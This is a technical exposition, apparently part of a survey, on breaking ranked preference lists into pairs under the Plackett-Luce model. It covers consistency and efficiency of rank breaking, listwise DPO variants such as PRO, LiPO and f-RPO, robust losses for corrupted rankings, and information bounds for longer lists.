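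We can see why this is enough by looking at the kth pick when i and j are both still available. If the analyst compares the picked item with everything left over, the chances that i beats j and that j beats i are in the ratio of their weights, w(i) to w(j). This holds at every stage, so the analyst can add up the wins across stages. The argument fails if some of the lower places are dropped, because which comparisons are kept then depends on later picks.

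The table shows how several choices of pairs affect the three-option example. Each entry is the logarithm of the ratio of two options' recorded wins in unlimited data, and it should equal the true difference between their rewards.

| Pairs kept from each ranking | A and B | B and C | A and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| First against second and third | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
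| Second against third | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| First against second | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Neighbouring places | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| First against third | 1.81 | 1.19 | 3.00 |
| Third against first and second | 1.52 | 1.05 | 2.58 |

If we keep only the bottom two items of a three-item ranking, we can treat their order as an ordinary pairwise comparison, because the annotator chose between just those two after picking the first item. This doesn't work for the top two, because both had to rank above the third item to be included.

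Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues prove in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* that comparing neighbouring places alone is consistent only when all the items are equally good. This method saves work, since the other comparisons follow from the neighbouring ones, but in the example it understates the difference between A and C by 0.58.

Using only the best and worst answers from each list overstates the difference between A and C by half, though it gives one clear comparison per prompt. The 2014 paper proves that this method is inconsistent for any noise that can take every real value, provided that the shape of the noise doesn't change with the rewards. A reward model trained on such pairs may still put the answers in the right order, as it does here, but its reward differences are the wrong size.

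### Weights for incomplete rankings

Annotators and users often give only part of a ranking. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) extends the condition to these cases. It assumes that the form of the report is fixed in advance, for example "name the best, then the fifth best", so only the items named are random.

Their method finds separators. A separator is an item whose relation to every other item in the list is known, with at least one item below it. Suppose someone reports that a is better than b and d, b is better than c, both c and d are better than e, and e is better than f. Item a is a separator because every other item is below it, and e is a separator because a, b, c and d are above it and f is below it. The order of b and d is unknown, so neither is a separator. Full breaking would extract 13 comparisons from this report. The consistent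 method keeps six: a against each of the other five items, and e against f. It drops seven true comparisons, including that b is better than c.

The comparisons for one separator must all have the same weight, but different separators can have different weights without making the estimate inconsistent. Khetan and Oh recommend a weight of 1/(K − p) for each comparison of a separator in place p. In the example, a's five comparisons each get a weight of 1/5, and e's single comparison gets a weight of 1.

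This rule gives the comparisons from each pick a total weight of 1. Full breaking with equal weights gives earlier picks more weight. In a complete ranking of nine answers, the first pick produces eight comparisons and the last produces one, although each is a single choice by the annotator. The full likelihood also counts each pick once, so the weighted pairs approximate it more closely than equally weighted pairs do.

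Khetan and Oh simulated rankings that each covered 128 of 1,024 items. When annotators reported the top of each list in order, weighted pairs gave estimates as accurate as those from the full likelihood, and equally weighted pairs gave worse ones. In another simulation, with separators in eight random places, the weighted method's error kept shrinking in proportion to 1/n, while a method that used the same number of randomly chosen pairs stopped improving. With few rankings, however, the inconsistent method can have the smaller error, because its estimates vary less from sample to sample.

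Weights can't fix the worst-item example. A report that C is worst has no separator, because nothing is ranked below C and the order of A and B is unknown. The analyst needs the full likelihood for that report.

### What breaking costs in precision

Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting a linear reward to complete rankings, with either the full likelihood or full breaking, converges to the true parameter. They also prove that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples, as maximum likelihood generally does when the model is correct. Their finite-sample bound is better for full breaking, but they think this is because their analysis of the full likelihood is loose.

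A simulation compared the estimate from pairs with the estimate from the full likelihood, using lists of four and nine answers and between 10 and 500 rankings. The feature vectors and the true parameter were drawn from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution. Both estimates converged as the number of rankings grew, and the full likelihood had the smaller error. The gap was larger for lists of nine than for lists of four.

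Zhu and colleagues show these results only as curves, but we can calculate the gap when the answers are equally good. The table gives the number of rankings each method needs to match the large-sample precision of the full likelihood with 100 rankings.

| Method | Lists of 4 | Lists of 9 | Very long lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full likelihood | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All pairs, weights 1/(K − p) | 103 | 103 | 100 |
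| All pairs, equal weights | 106 | 114 | 133 |
| Random disjoint pairs | 192 | 309 | 400 |

Full breaking therefore requires few extra rankings for lists of the length that InstructGPT used. When the answers differ in quality, the number of extra rankings depends on the pair. In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, full breaking requires 5% more rankings to estimate the difference in reward between A and C equally well, 9% more for B and C, and less than 1% more for A and B.

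Independence-preserving breaking gives much less accurate estimates. In a simulation by Hajek and colleagues with 1,024 items, cutting complete rankings into disjoint pairs raised the mean squared error about fourfold when all items were equally good, and about sixfold when their rewards ranged from −2 to 2. An analyst worried about dependence should keep all the pairs and correct the standard errors.

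Experiments on real rankings are harder to interpret. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues tested an estimator that solves a set of linear equations built from the pair counts. On simulated data, it matched the mean squared error of ten steps of Hunter's algorithm, which fits the full likelihood. It did worse on rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. But the researchers treated the full likelihood's estimate from all 5,000 rankings as the truth, and they think the Plackett-Luce model fits these data poorly. When the model is wrong, the two methods can converge to different rewards, so disagreement with the full likelihood doesn't show that the pairs gave a worse answer.

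### When breaking is worth it

Simpler code is a weak reason to break complete rankings into pairs. The pair loss is an ordinary logistic loss, which machine-learning libraries provide, but the Plackett-Luce loss takes only a few more lines of code. Speed is also a weak reason, because scoring the answers takes most of the computation with either loss.

Pairs make it easier to combine data from different sources. Direct comparisons, rankings and purchases can all become records of one item beating another, which a single training program can read. The Plackett-Luce likelihood can pool the same sources, but it requires a record of every item offered each time. A dataset of pairs should still record which list each comparison came from. Without that label, an engineer can't keep a list's comparisons in one batch, weight them correctly or compute valid standard errors. Experiments with MoPLEx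 showed that the lists also help separate groups of annotators with different tastes.

For incomplete rankings, the case for breaking depends on what is missing. If the annotator orders the top few answers and leaves the rest, the full likelihood is just as easy to compute. It is harder to compute if she identifies only, say, the tenth-best answer and the unordered set of nine above it, because the likelihood is then a sum over the 362,880 possible orders of those nine. Breaking needs only one comparison for each answer below the tenth, but Khetan and Oh find that it can increase the squared error by roughly a factor of p for reports about place p, which would be ten here. Alternatively, the race version of the model turns the sum into a single integral over the tenth arrival time, which a computer can evaluate numerically.

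Full breaking assumes less about the noise than the full Plackett-Luce likelihood does, which is the best statistical argument for it. If an annotator discards the worst answer first, the Gumbel noise has its sign flipped. Her pairwise choices still follow Bradley-Terry, because flipping the sign of both Gumbel errors doesn't change the distribution of their difference. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, full breaking therefore still converges to differences of 1 between A and B and 1 between B and C, while the full Plackett-Luce likelihood converges to 1.00 and 0.90.

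Partial breakings aren't robust in this way. For flipped Gumbel noise, Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove the reverse of their condition, so the analyst has to compare an item with everything above it. For noise with a symmetric distribution, such as Thurstone's normal errors, only full breaking is consistent, and the analyst also has to replace σ with the pair probabilities for that noise. If lists are short and an engineer has doubts about how annotators reach their rankings, they may reasonably choose full breaking and accept its 6% loss of efficiency for lists of four to avoid a bias that more data won't remove.

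## Training language models on ranked lists

Language model developers fit a reward only as a means of improving the model's answers. They call the model they are training the policy and write π(a|x) for the probability that it gives answer a to prompt x. One way to improve a policy with rankings is to fit a reward model, then train the policy to give answers with high rewards, as InstructGPT's developers did with pairs. The other is to write the ranking likelihood in terms of the policy and skip the reward model.

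### Two routes from rankings to a policy

On the reward-model route, an engineer fits a network r(x, a) with the Plackett-Luce loss. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to increase

E[r(x, a)] − β E[log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))]

Both averages are over answers sampled from the policy. The reference model π_ref is usually the policy's starting point. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and β sets the penalty for moving. Rewards in the Plackett-Luce model are in units of the annotators' noise, so β is too. If the annotators were twice as noisy, the fitted rewards would be half as large, and a policy trained with the same β would stay closer to the reference.

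Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference data, without a reward model or sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it for pairs in 2023 and sketched a version for rankings in an appendix, as de Vries, Lawrence and Dai (2026) note in *Follow the Winners*. The policy and the reference model each calculate the probability of every answer in the list, and the reference model's probabilities can be calculated in advance and stored.

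DPO learns only from the listed answers, while a reward model can also score answers that the policy starts to write later. Online versions of DPO reduce this drawback by sampling new lists from the current policy, but the new answers must then be ranked, in practice often by a reward model.

### Deriving the ranking form of DPO

For a given prompt x, multiply the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescale them to add up to 1:

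π\*(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(a|x) exp(r(x, a)/β) over all possible answers. With this definition, the objective above becomes

β log Z(x) − β E[log(π(a|x)/π\*(a|x))]

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The best policy is therefore π\*.

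Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum covers every text the model could write. But we can still take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, a) = β log(π\*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β log Z(x)

Suppose only three answers are possible, with rewards 2, 1 and 0 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and let β = 1. Then Z = 4.624, and the best policy has probabilities 0.799, 0.147 and 0.054. The logarithms of the ratios of these probabilities to the reference probabilities are 0.469, −0.531 and −1.531. Each equals the answer's reward minus log Z = 1.531, so the log ratios differ by the same amounts as the rewards.

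Now substitute the expression for r into the Plackett-Luce formula. At every stage, the numerator and each term of the denominator contain the same factor, exp(β log Z(x)), so it cancels. This is the same property that makes rankings uninformative about a constant added to all the rewards for one prompt. The unknown π\* is then replaced by the policy we are training. Writing

s(a) = β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x))

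for an answer's score, the loss for a ranking σ is

L = ∑ₖ [log(exp s(σ(k)) + … + exp s(σ(K))) − s(σ(k))], with k running from 1 to K − 1

With K = 2, this is the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)), where σ is the sigmoid. For any K, it is the loss used to fit a reward model, with the policy's score in place of the reward.

Some of the theory of linear rewards carries over to policies whose log-probabilities are linear in θ, apart from a constant for each prompt. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses such policies. The constant cancels within a list, so the loss is convex in θ if the lists are fixed in advance. It is generally not convex when the policy samples its own lists, because changing θ then also changes the data.

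### A list of three answers

Suppose an annotator ranks three answers in the order A, B, C. Training has so far raised the policy's log-probability of A by 4 and lowered those of B and C by 2 and 6. With β = 0.1, the scores are 0.4, −0.2 and −0.6.

The weights of A, B and C are the exponentials of their scores, which come to 1.492, 0.819 and 0.549. The model picks A first with probability 0.522 and then B over C with probability 0.599, so the ranking has probability 0.312 and the loss is 1.164. At the start of training, all the scores were 0 and the loss was log 6, or 1.792.

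If we subtract 10 from all three log-ratios, the loss stays at 1.164, although each answer is now about 22,000 times less likely. The loss depends only on differences between the log-ratios, so it doesn't stop the policy from moving probability away from all the listed answers and towards text that nobody ranked. In principle, the rankings can't rule this out, because Z(x) has cancelled.

In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) had to add a small loss for predicting the next word, because their models otherwise lost the ability to write coherent text.

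### Which parts of a ranking a loss uses

List losses differ in how much of the ranking they use. A winner-against-the-rest loss keeps only the first factor of the Plackett-Luce product, which is the likelihood for winner-only feedback. Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use this loss in *STAIF* to train models to follow complicated instructions, with one good answer and three bad ones per prompt. They point out that it is mathematically the same as InfoNCE, a standard contrastive learning loss.

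Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO), introduced by Song, Yu and colleagues in 2024, shaped later list losses. It uses the full Plackett-Luce product and scores each answer by the policy's average log-probability per token, with no reference model. An extra loss for imitating the best answer keeps the policy's text fluent.

LiPO, which Liu, Qin and colleagues also released in 2024, borrows from search engines, where putting the right result at the top matters most. Its main version compares all pairs of answers and weights each pair using a search metric. A pair gets more weight when the answers' quality labels are further apart and when swapping their current places would change the metric more. If answers A, B and C have labels 2, 1 and 0 and the policy already ranks them in that order, the pair A and C gets about 11 times the weight of the pair B and C.

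The table shows how four losses treat the example above. A negative gradient means that a training step raises the answer's score.

| Loss | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ranking | −0.478 | −0.115 | +0.593 |
| Winner against the rest | −0.478 | +0.286 | +0.192 |
| DPO on the top two answers | −0.354 | +0.354 | 0 |
| LiPO weights | −0.665 | +0.209 | +0.456 |

Only the full-ranking loss raises B. The winner-against-the-rest loss lowers B more than C because B currently has the higher score, even though B is the better answer. This may not matter if the only goal is for the policy to write answers like A. But if the policy rarely writes anything as good as A and has to learn that B is better than C, the winner-against-the-rest loss discards useful information.

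Search-metric weights also lose the link to Plackett-Luce, because they break the condition for consistent pairs, which requires each place to have the same weight against every place below it. In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, LiPO's label weights change the difference between A and C from 2 to 2.16. This error is small, and LiPO is meant to produce a good order, not correct differences.

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, depart further from the likelihood. Their method, f-RPO, treats a ranking as samples from two distributions, one of preferred answers and one of less-preferred answers, and trains the policy to tell them apart. An answer in the middle of the list belongs partly to both. With three answers, one version of the loss is proportional to

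−6σ(s(A)) − σ(s(B)) + 7σ(s(C))

where σ is the sigmoid. Each score enters on its own instead of through differences, so a shift in all the scores changes the loss. The minimum requires A and B to become more probable than under the reference model and C to become less probable. Haldar and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a better answer never gets a lower score than a worse one. They don't claim that score differences predict how often people prefer one answer to another.

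### List losses against pairwise losses

A fair comparison would use the same rankings for both losses and include every pair in the pairwise loss. The experiment by Haldar and colleagues comes closest. They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 1,675 rankings of five answers, ordered by a reward model. They trained with each loss for the same number of steps, using 16 rankings per step for the list loss and 160 pairs per step for DPO, the pairwise loss. Since five answers make ten pairs, both losses seem to have used the same labels.

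They then measured how well each policy's probabilities ordered the answers to 369 test prompts. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match with the reward model's order and averages 0 for a random order.

| Model | Before training | DPO on pairs | Plackett-Luce DPO | f-RPO, best version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.113 | 0.165 |
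| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.043 | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.154 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.439 | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.486 |

The list version of DPO did slightly better than the pairwise version at every model size. For the 1.5B model, the gain of 0.005 is about as large as the standard error over five training runs. The small gain fits the theory of rank breaking, since keeping all the pairs wastes little information when lists are short. Changing the type of loss made a much bigger difference than moving from pairs to lists.

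Training that improved a model's ordering of responses also didn't always improve its writing. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, GPT-4.1 mini compared the trained models' answers with those of the untrained base models. Plackett-Luce DPO won 68.9% of comparisons with Llama 3B, 56.5% with Qwen 1.5B, 51.3% with Gemma 2B and 48.6% with Llama 8B. The total-variation version of f-RPO, which uses the sigmoids above, won between 55.3% and 94.8% with the same models. Haldar and colleagues didn't report win rates for pairwise DPO, so these figures don't show whether lists improve writing more than pairs do.

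Wu and colleagues compared the list loss with pairwise DPO on UltraFeedback's lists of four answers. They measured Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Qwen3-8B scored 0.362 with the list loss and 0.316 with pairwise DPO, which means it ordered about 68% and 66% of pairs correctly. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B did slightly better with pairwise DPO, at 0.298 against 0.288. The pairwise loss used chosen and rejected answers from the lists, but it isn't clear that it used all six pairs in each list, so the larger model's gain from the list loss may come partly from extra labels.

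The comparison on video captions was less equal. Blume and colleagues started with a detailed caption and had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, add one error at a time, such as a wrong object or action. Each caption kept all the errors of the one before, so the number of errors determined the ranking. They trained two models that take video as input, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on about 8,000 of these caption sequences from each of two video collections, PE-Video and MSR-VTT. The full-ranking loss used every caption in order, the winner-against-the-rest loss ignored the order of the worse captions, and DPO used only the top two.

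| Test | Model | DPO | Winner against the rest | Full ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance on PE-Video, out of 10 | PerceptionLM | 7.57 | 7.57 | 7.67 |
| Relevance on PE-Video, out of 10 | Qwen2.5-VL | 7.33 | 7.35 | 7.46 |
| Relevance on MSR-VTT, out of 10 | PerceptionLM | 7.29 | 7.31 | 7.38 |
| Relevance on MSR-VTT, out of 10 | Qwen2.5-VL | 7.12 | 7.11 | 7.21 |
| VDC captioning accuracy | PerceptionLM | 43.6% | 43.8% | 44.5% |
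| VDC captioning accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL | 45.4% | 45.5% | 45.3% |
| Long multiple-choice questions | PerceptionLM | 64.4% | 64.2% | 64.4% |
| Long multiple-choice questions | Qwen2.5-VL | 82.6% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Training on the full ranking consistently raised relevance by about 0.1 points over DPO, but it sometimes made no difference on the other tests. The winner-against-the-rest loss used the same captions as the full ranking but did only about as well as DPO, so most of the gain seems to have come from the order of the worse captions. For Qwen2.5-VL on PE-Video, the gain also depended on training the part of the model that processes the video. With that part frozen, relevance was 7.34 for the full ranking and 7.33 for DPO.

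Claude 3.7 Sonnet both built the chains and judged the relevance of the captions. Blume and colleagues checked its scores against GPT-OSS-20B's and found a correlation of 0.72 for relevance. They also asked people to compare captions for 100 videos. People preferred the full-ranking model to DPO 56% of the time and to the winner-against-the-rest model 53% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split.

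Hong and colleagues tested whether training on more bad answers helps. For each instruction, a language model wrote one answer that met all the requirements and three that didn't. To get the bad answers, they dropped half of the subjective requirements from the instruction, dropped all of them, or reversed them. The table shows the percentage of prompts in two instruction-following benchmarks for which the trained model met every requirement under strict checking.

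| Model | Benchmark | One bad answer | Three bad answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 76.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFBench | 34.0 | 38.4 |
| Tulu3-8B | IFEval | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Tulu3-8B | IFBench | 31.6 | 35.0 |

The method's second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that pass automatic checks. After this stage, the advantage of using three bad answers shrank to 2.9 points for Tulu3-8B on IFEval and to 2.0 points in the other three cases.

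All of these results come from single training runs. The version with three bad answers was trained on twice as many answers per prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the list loss from that of extra data. Training DPO on three pairs, with the good answer against each bad one, would have been a closer control. The loss also doesn't use the natural order of the bad answers, where dropping half of the requirements is presumably less harmful than reversing them all.

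### When the rankings are wrong

Wu and colleagues also deliberately corrupted UltraFeedback's training rankings and tested the models on clean ones. In near-tie corruption, they swapped the two neighbouring answers with the closest quality scores, which reverses one of the six pairs. In top-rank corruption, they moved a lower-ranked answer to first place.

To protect against such errors, they changed the loss. For a chosen number ρ between 0 and 1, the robust loss is

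(1 − ρ) × (loss of the observed ranking) + ρ × (loss of the worst possible ranking)

Sorting the answers from lowest to highest score gives the worst ranking, so there is no need to search all K! orders. Every ranking has the same product of weights in its numerators, so only the denominators matter, and they are largest when the answers with the largest weights are picked last. In the example with scores 0.4, −0.2 and −0.6, the worst ranking is C, B, A, with a loss of 2.688. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 1.164 + 0.05 × 2.688 = 1.240.

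The extra term penalises confidence. For a single comparison of two answers, the ordinary loss keeps falling as their scores move apart, but the robust loss with ρ = 0.05 is lowest when the scores differ by 2.94, where the model gives the observed result a probability of 95%.

The table gives Kendall's τ for Qwen3-8B.

| Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | List loss | Robust list loss, ρ = 0.05 | Robust list loss, ρ = 0.10 |
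| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near-tie swaps in 40% of lists | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near-tie swaps in all lists | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong winner in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong winner in all lists | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The ordinary list loss was more robust than pairwise DPO when every list had the wrong winner, probably because the other three answers keep their correct order, so the later picks still contain useful information. The robust loss did slightly better than the ordinary list loss with ρ = 0.05, but worse in every row with ρ = 0.10. An engineer would have to tune ρ without knowing how many rankings are wrong.

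Wu and colleagues then generated answers from the policy during training and ranked them with a reward model. The table shows how often that reward model scored the trained policy's answer higher than the starting model's.

| Model | ρ | Two answers per prompt | Four answers per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.02 | 62.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.05 | 56.2% | 61.7% |
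| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.02 | 66.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 69.5% | 71.9% |

Without the robust term, longer lists didn't help, even though they gave the policy twice as many ranked answers per prompt. Wu and colleagues suggest that the reward model makes more mistakes when ranking four answers. The best results came from training on four answers with a robust term, but for both models the same ρ also improved training on pairs.

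*LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the uncertainty from data instead of choosing ρ. It fits a first policy on some of the rankings and uses the rest to work out which reward differences are plausible for a new list. A second round of training then maximises the policy's expected log-likelihood under the least favourable of these differences. With Qwen3-8B and lists of six answers from the Nectar dataset, the method ordered 66.6% of pairs correctly, against 66.5% for ordinary DPO. It improved the estimates of uncertainty slightly, as the sets of rankings needed to include the true one at a given rate were 2.78% smaller.

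### Rankings without human choices

Most of these rankings didn't come from people. Haldar and colleagues used a reward model to rank the answers, and UltraFeedback's scores come from AI feedback. Blume and colleagues built the order into their captions, and Hong and colleagues deliberately created the bad answers.

The Plackett-Luce likelihood assumes a noisy judge, but a reward model that sorts answers by score returns the same order every time. In the lists of Haldar and colleagues, the median gap between the best and worst answers' scores was 17.9 before filtering. They kept lists with gaps between neighbours as small as 0.5. If we read the scores as Bradley-Terry rewards, people would prefer the better answer 62% of the time at a gap of 0.5, and practically always at a gap of 17.9. The sorted order doesn't include the size of the gaps, so a policy trained on it has to treat a narrow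 win as being as reliable as a clear one.

Fixed orders also weaken the link between β and the penalty for leaving the reference model. If A always beats B, the best difference between their scores is infinite for every positive β. How far the policy moves from the reference model then depends on the number of training steps, the learning rate and any extra loss terms. The scores can still put answers in a useful order, but their differences no longer measure how consistently rankers prefer one answer to another.

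Independence of irrelevant alternatives is also hard to justify for caption chains, because neighbouring captions are nearly identical. A person who overlooks a wrong color in one caption will probably overlook it in all the later captions that contain it, so their errors would be correlated. The constructed order avoids this problem only because no person ranks the captions.

Synthetic lists may also contain shortcuts. Haldar and colleagues used a deliberately weak model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to write one of the five answers, and it came last in 80% of the lists before filtering. A policy could do fairly well on the ranking test by recognising that model's style. Filtering out close calls makes the labels more reliable, but it removes the cases where people would disagree most, which could be used to test a model of noisy choice.

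## How much a longer ranking teaches

A ranking of four answers contains more information than a comparison of two, but it takes longer to produce. If an engineer pays a fixed price per query, the relevant measure is the information in each ranking. If the annotator's reading time is the main expense, the measure is the information per answer shown, because one list of four takes about as much reading as two pairs.

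Both quantities are easy to calculate when the answers are equally good. Suppose j answers remain at some stage of the ranking. The annotator picks each with probability 1/j, so the pick adds (1/j)(1 − 1/j) to the information about each answer's reward, and 1 − 1/j over all j answers. Adding up the stages from j = K down to j = 2 gives

K − H_K

where H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K is the K-th harmonic number. For a pair this is 0.5, and for a list of four it is 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.92. One list of four is therefore worth 3.83 separate comparisons, or almost twice as much as the two pairs that take the same reading.

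| List length K | Value of one ranking, in separate comparisons | Information per answer shown, relative to pairs | Variance factor 1/(1 − H_K/K) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 1.56 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 1.92 | 2.09 |
| 7 | 8.81 | 2.52 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 12.3 | 2.74 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 190 | 3.79 | 1.05 |

Longer rankings provide more information in total, but at most 4 times as much per answer shown as a comparison of two answers. A ranking of four answers already provides almost twice as much per answer.

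Ranking long lists looks less efficient if annotators spend more time deciding than reading. Even with the best sorting method, an annotator who compares answers two at a time may need five comparisons to sort four answers and 19 to sort nine. The resulting rankings are worth only 3.83 and 12.3 separate comparisons.

### Unrelated items

Hajek and colleagues used the same harmonic sum to limit how accurately anyone can estimate N items that each have their own free reward. Their tool was the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard result that the variance of an unbiased estimator can't be lower than the inverse of the information. For lists of length K, the worst-case squared error, summed over all the items, is at least

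1/(1 − H_K/K) × (N − 1)²/(nK)

The product nK is the total number of items shown, counting repeats. If each of 1,000 items appears 100 times, the bound allows a typical error per item of 0.20 with pairs, 0.14 with lists of four and 0.13 with lists of seven. Pairs require 50,000 queries, while lists of seven require about 14,300.

The factor falls towards 1 because the ranking of a very long list reveals almost everything about the annotator's noisy impressions. Hajek and colleagues also considered an oracle with access to the noisy rewards, not just their order. Each noisy reward carries one unit of information about its item. Ranking a pair recovers only a quarter of that information, and ranking a list of nine recovers 69%.

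Even the oracle needs the number of items shown to grow in proportion to N. Hajek and colleagues proved that showing on the order of N log N items is enough when the sets are chosen at random and the rewards lie within a fixed range, whether the analyst uses the full likelihood or breaks the rankings into pairs. Apart from constant factors, their upper bounds on the error depend on the list length only through nK. The constants are no smaller for long lists than for pairs, so the bounds don't show the fourfold difference between the two.

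The choice of sets matters as well as their length. In the comparison graph, each item is a point, and two items are linked if they appear in the same list. A list of length K adds 1/(K − 1) to the strength of each link between its items. For fixed N and nK, the upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to the graph's algebraic connectivity, which is zero when the items fall into two groups with no links between them. Randomly chosen sets give high connectivity. Long lists also connect items with less reading. Linking nine items in pairs takes at least eight pairs, or 16 items to read, while a single list links them with nine.

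In the simulation, the error approached the Cramér-Rao limit as the number of rankings grew. Using pairs instead of longer rankings increased the error more when the items differed in quality, probably because the two items in a random pair are often far apart in reward. A comparison between items whose rewards differ by 2 provides only 42% as much information as one between items with equal rewards. In a long list, most items also have others close to them in reward.

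### When the annotator names only the winner

With winner-only feedback, the annotator makes just the first pick, so the information is 1 − 1/K. This is 0.5 for a pair and 0.75 for a list of four, and it can't exceed 1. Naming the best of a thousand equally good answers therefore gives less information than two pairwise comparisons. Longer lists also give less information per answer shown, with a list of nine giving 40% as much per answer as a pair.

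Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, proved a similar result for a learner that can choose each set after seeing the earlier winners. With the largest weight set to 1, the learner has to output a ranking that reverses no pair whose weights differ by ε or more, and it may fail with probability at most δ. The number of queries it needs is of order

(N/ε²) log(N/δ)

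for every K. They gave algorithms that achieve this rate and proved that no algorithm that treats the items' labels symmetrically can improve on it.

One of the algorithms, Beat-the-Pivot, shows why the list length cancels. It first finds a nearly best item, called the pivot. Then it divides the others into groups of K − 1, adds the pivot to every group, and repeatedly queries each group for its winner. It ranks the items by how often they beat the pivot.

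Suppose the algorithm has to compare 100 items with the pivot. It has 100 groups to query if it uses pairs, and only ten if K = 11. But if the items in a group of 11 are equally good, the winner is either the pivot or a given item in only 2/11 of the queries, and the other queries don't help to compare those two. Each group therefore needs 5.5 times as many queries as a pair, and the total falls by only 45%. The saving stays below half however large the groups are.

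The learner gains much more if the annotator names the best m items in order. The pivot and its rivals then appear in the reports about m times as often, and the number of queries falls to order (N/(mε²)) log(N/δ). Similarly, the information calculation for the top three of nine equally good answers gives 8/9 + 7/8 + 6/7 = 2.62, which is 2.95 times as much as for the winner alone.

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, found the same pattern when the learner only has to find a nearly best item. Longer lists did not improve the rate with winner-only feedback, but reporting the top m items could reduce the number of queries by a factor of m.

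These are worst-case results, and some problems are easier. In later work on finding the best item, Saha and Gopalan gave an algorithm whose query bound is proportional to Θ/K, where Θ is the largest total weight of any K items. If the best item has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0.99, this ratio is close to 1 for every K. If the rest have weight 0.01, it falls from 0.505 for pairs to 0.109 for lists of ten. Longer lists help in the second case because the clear favorite wins most contests against nine others, and each win counts against all nine.

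### Linear rewards from a fixed dataset

When rewards are linear in known features, a list helps to estimate the d entries of θ, which also determine the rewards of answers that nobody ranked. Zhu and colleagues analyzed this case for a dataset that the learner can't add to. They measured the estimate's error with the matrix Σ, the average over all pairs in the lists of

(φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′))(φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′))ᵀ

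The error ‖θ̂ − θ‖ in the norm defined by Σ is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences between answers ranked together.

Their Theorem 4.1 covers the full likelihood. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

C √(K⁴(d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²)

where C is a constant, γ depends on the norm bound B, and the analyst can make λ small when the data cover every direction. Theorem 4.2 covers breaking into all pairs and gives the same form of bound without K⁴, but with a somewhat different γ.

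Neither theorem shows a benefit from longer lists. Ignoring λ and γ, the bound for the full likelihood is four times as large for lists of four as for pairs, so matching the bound for pairs would take 16 times as many rankings. Zhu and colleagues thought the dependence on K in their bounds was probably loose. They considered only short lists, for which K can be treated as a constant.

We can check how loose it is when the answers are equally good. In large samples, the full likelihood's expected squared error in the same norm is

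2d/((K − H_K)n)

This is 4d/n for pairs, 1.04d/n for lists of four and 0.32d/n for lists of nine. In this case, the growth with K comes entirely from the proof, and the actual error shrinks as lists get longer.

### Why a good estimate can give a bad policy

A small average error doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the best answers may differ from those in the dataset. The bound of Zhu and colleagues on the suboptimality gap, the expected true reward lost by following the learned policy, therefore multiplies the estimation error by a coverage term:

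‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) E[φ(x, π\*(x)) − v]‖

Here π\* is the policy that always gives the best answer, and v is a reference vector that the analyst chooses. Suppose ranked answers typically differ by 0.1 in some direction of feature space, while the best answers are 1 away from v in that direction. The coverage term is then about 10, and the bound requires 100 times as many rankings as with a coverage term of 1.

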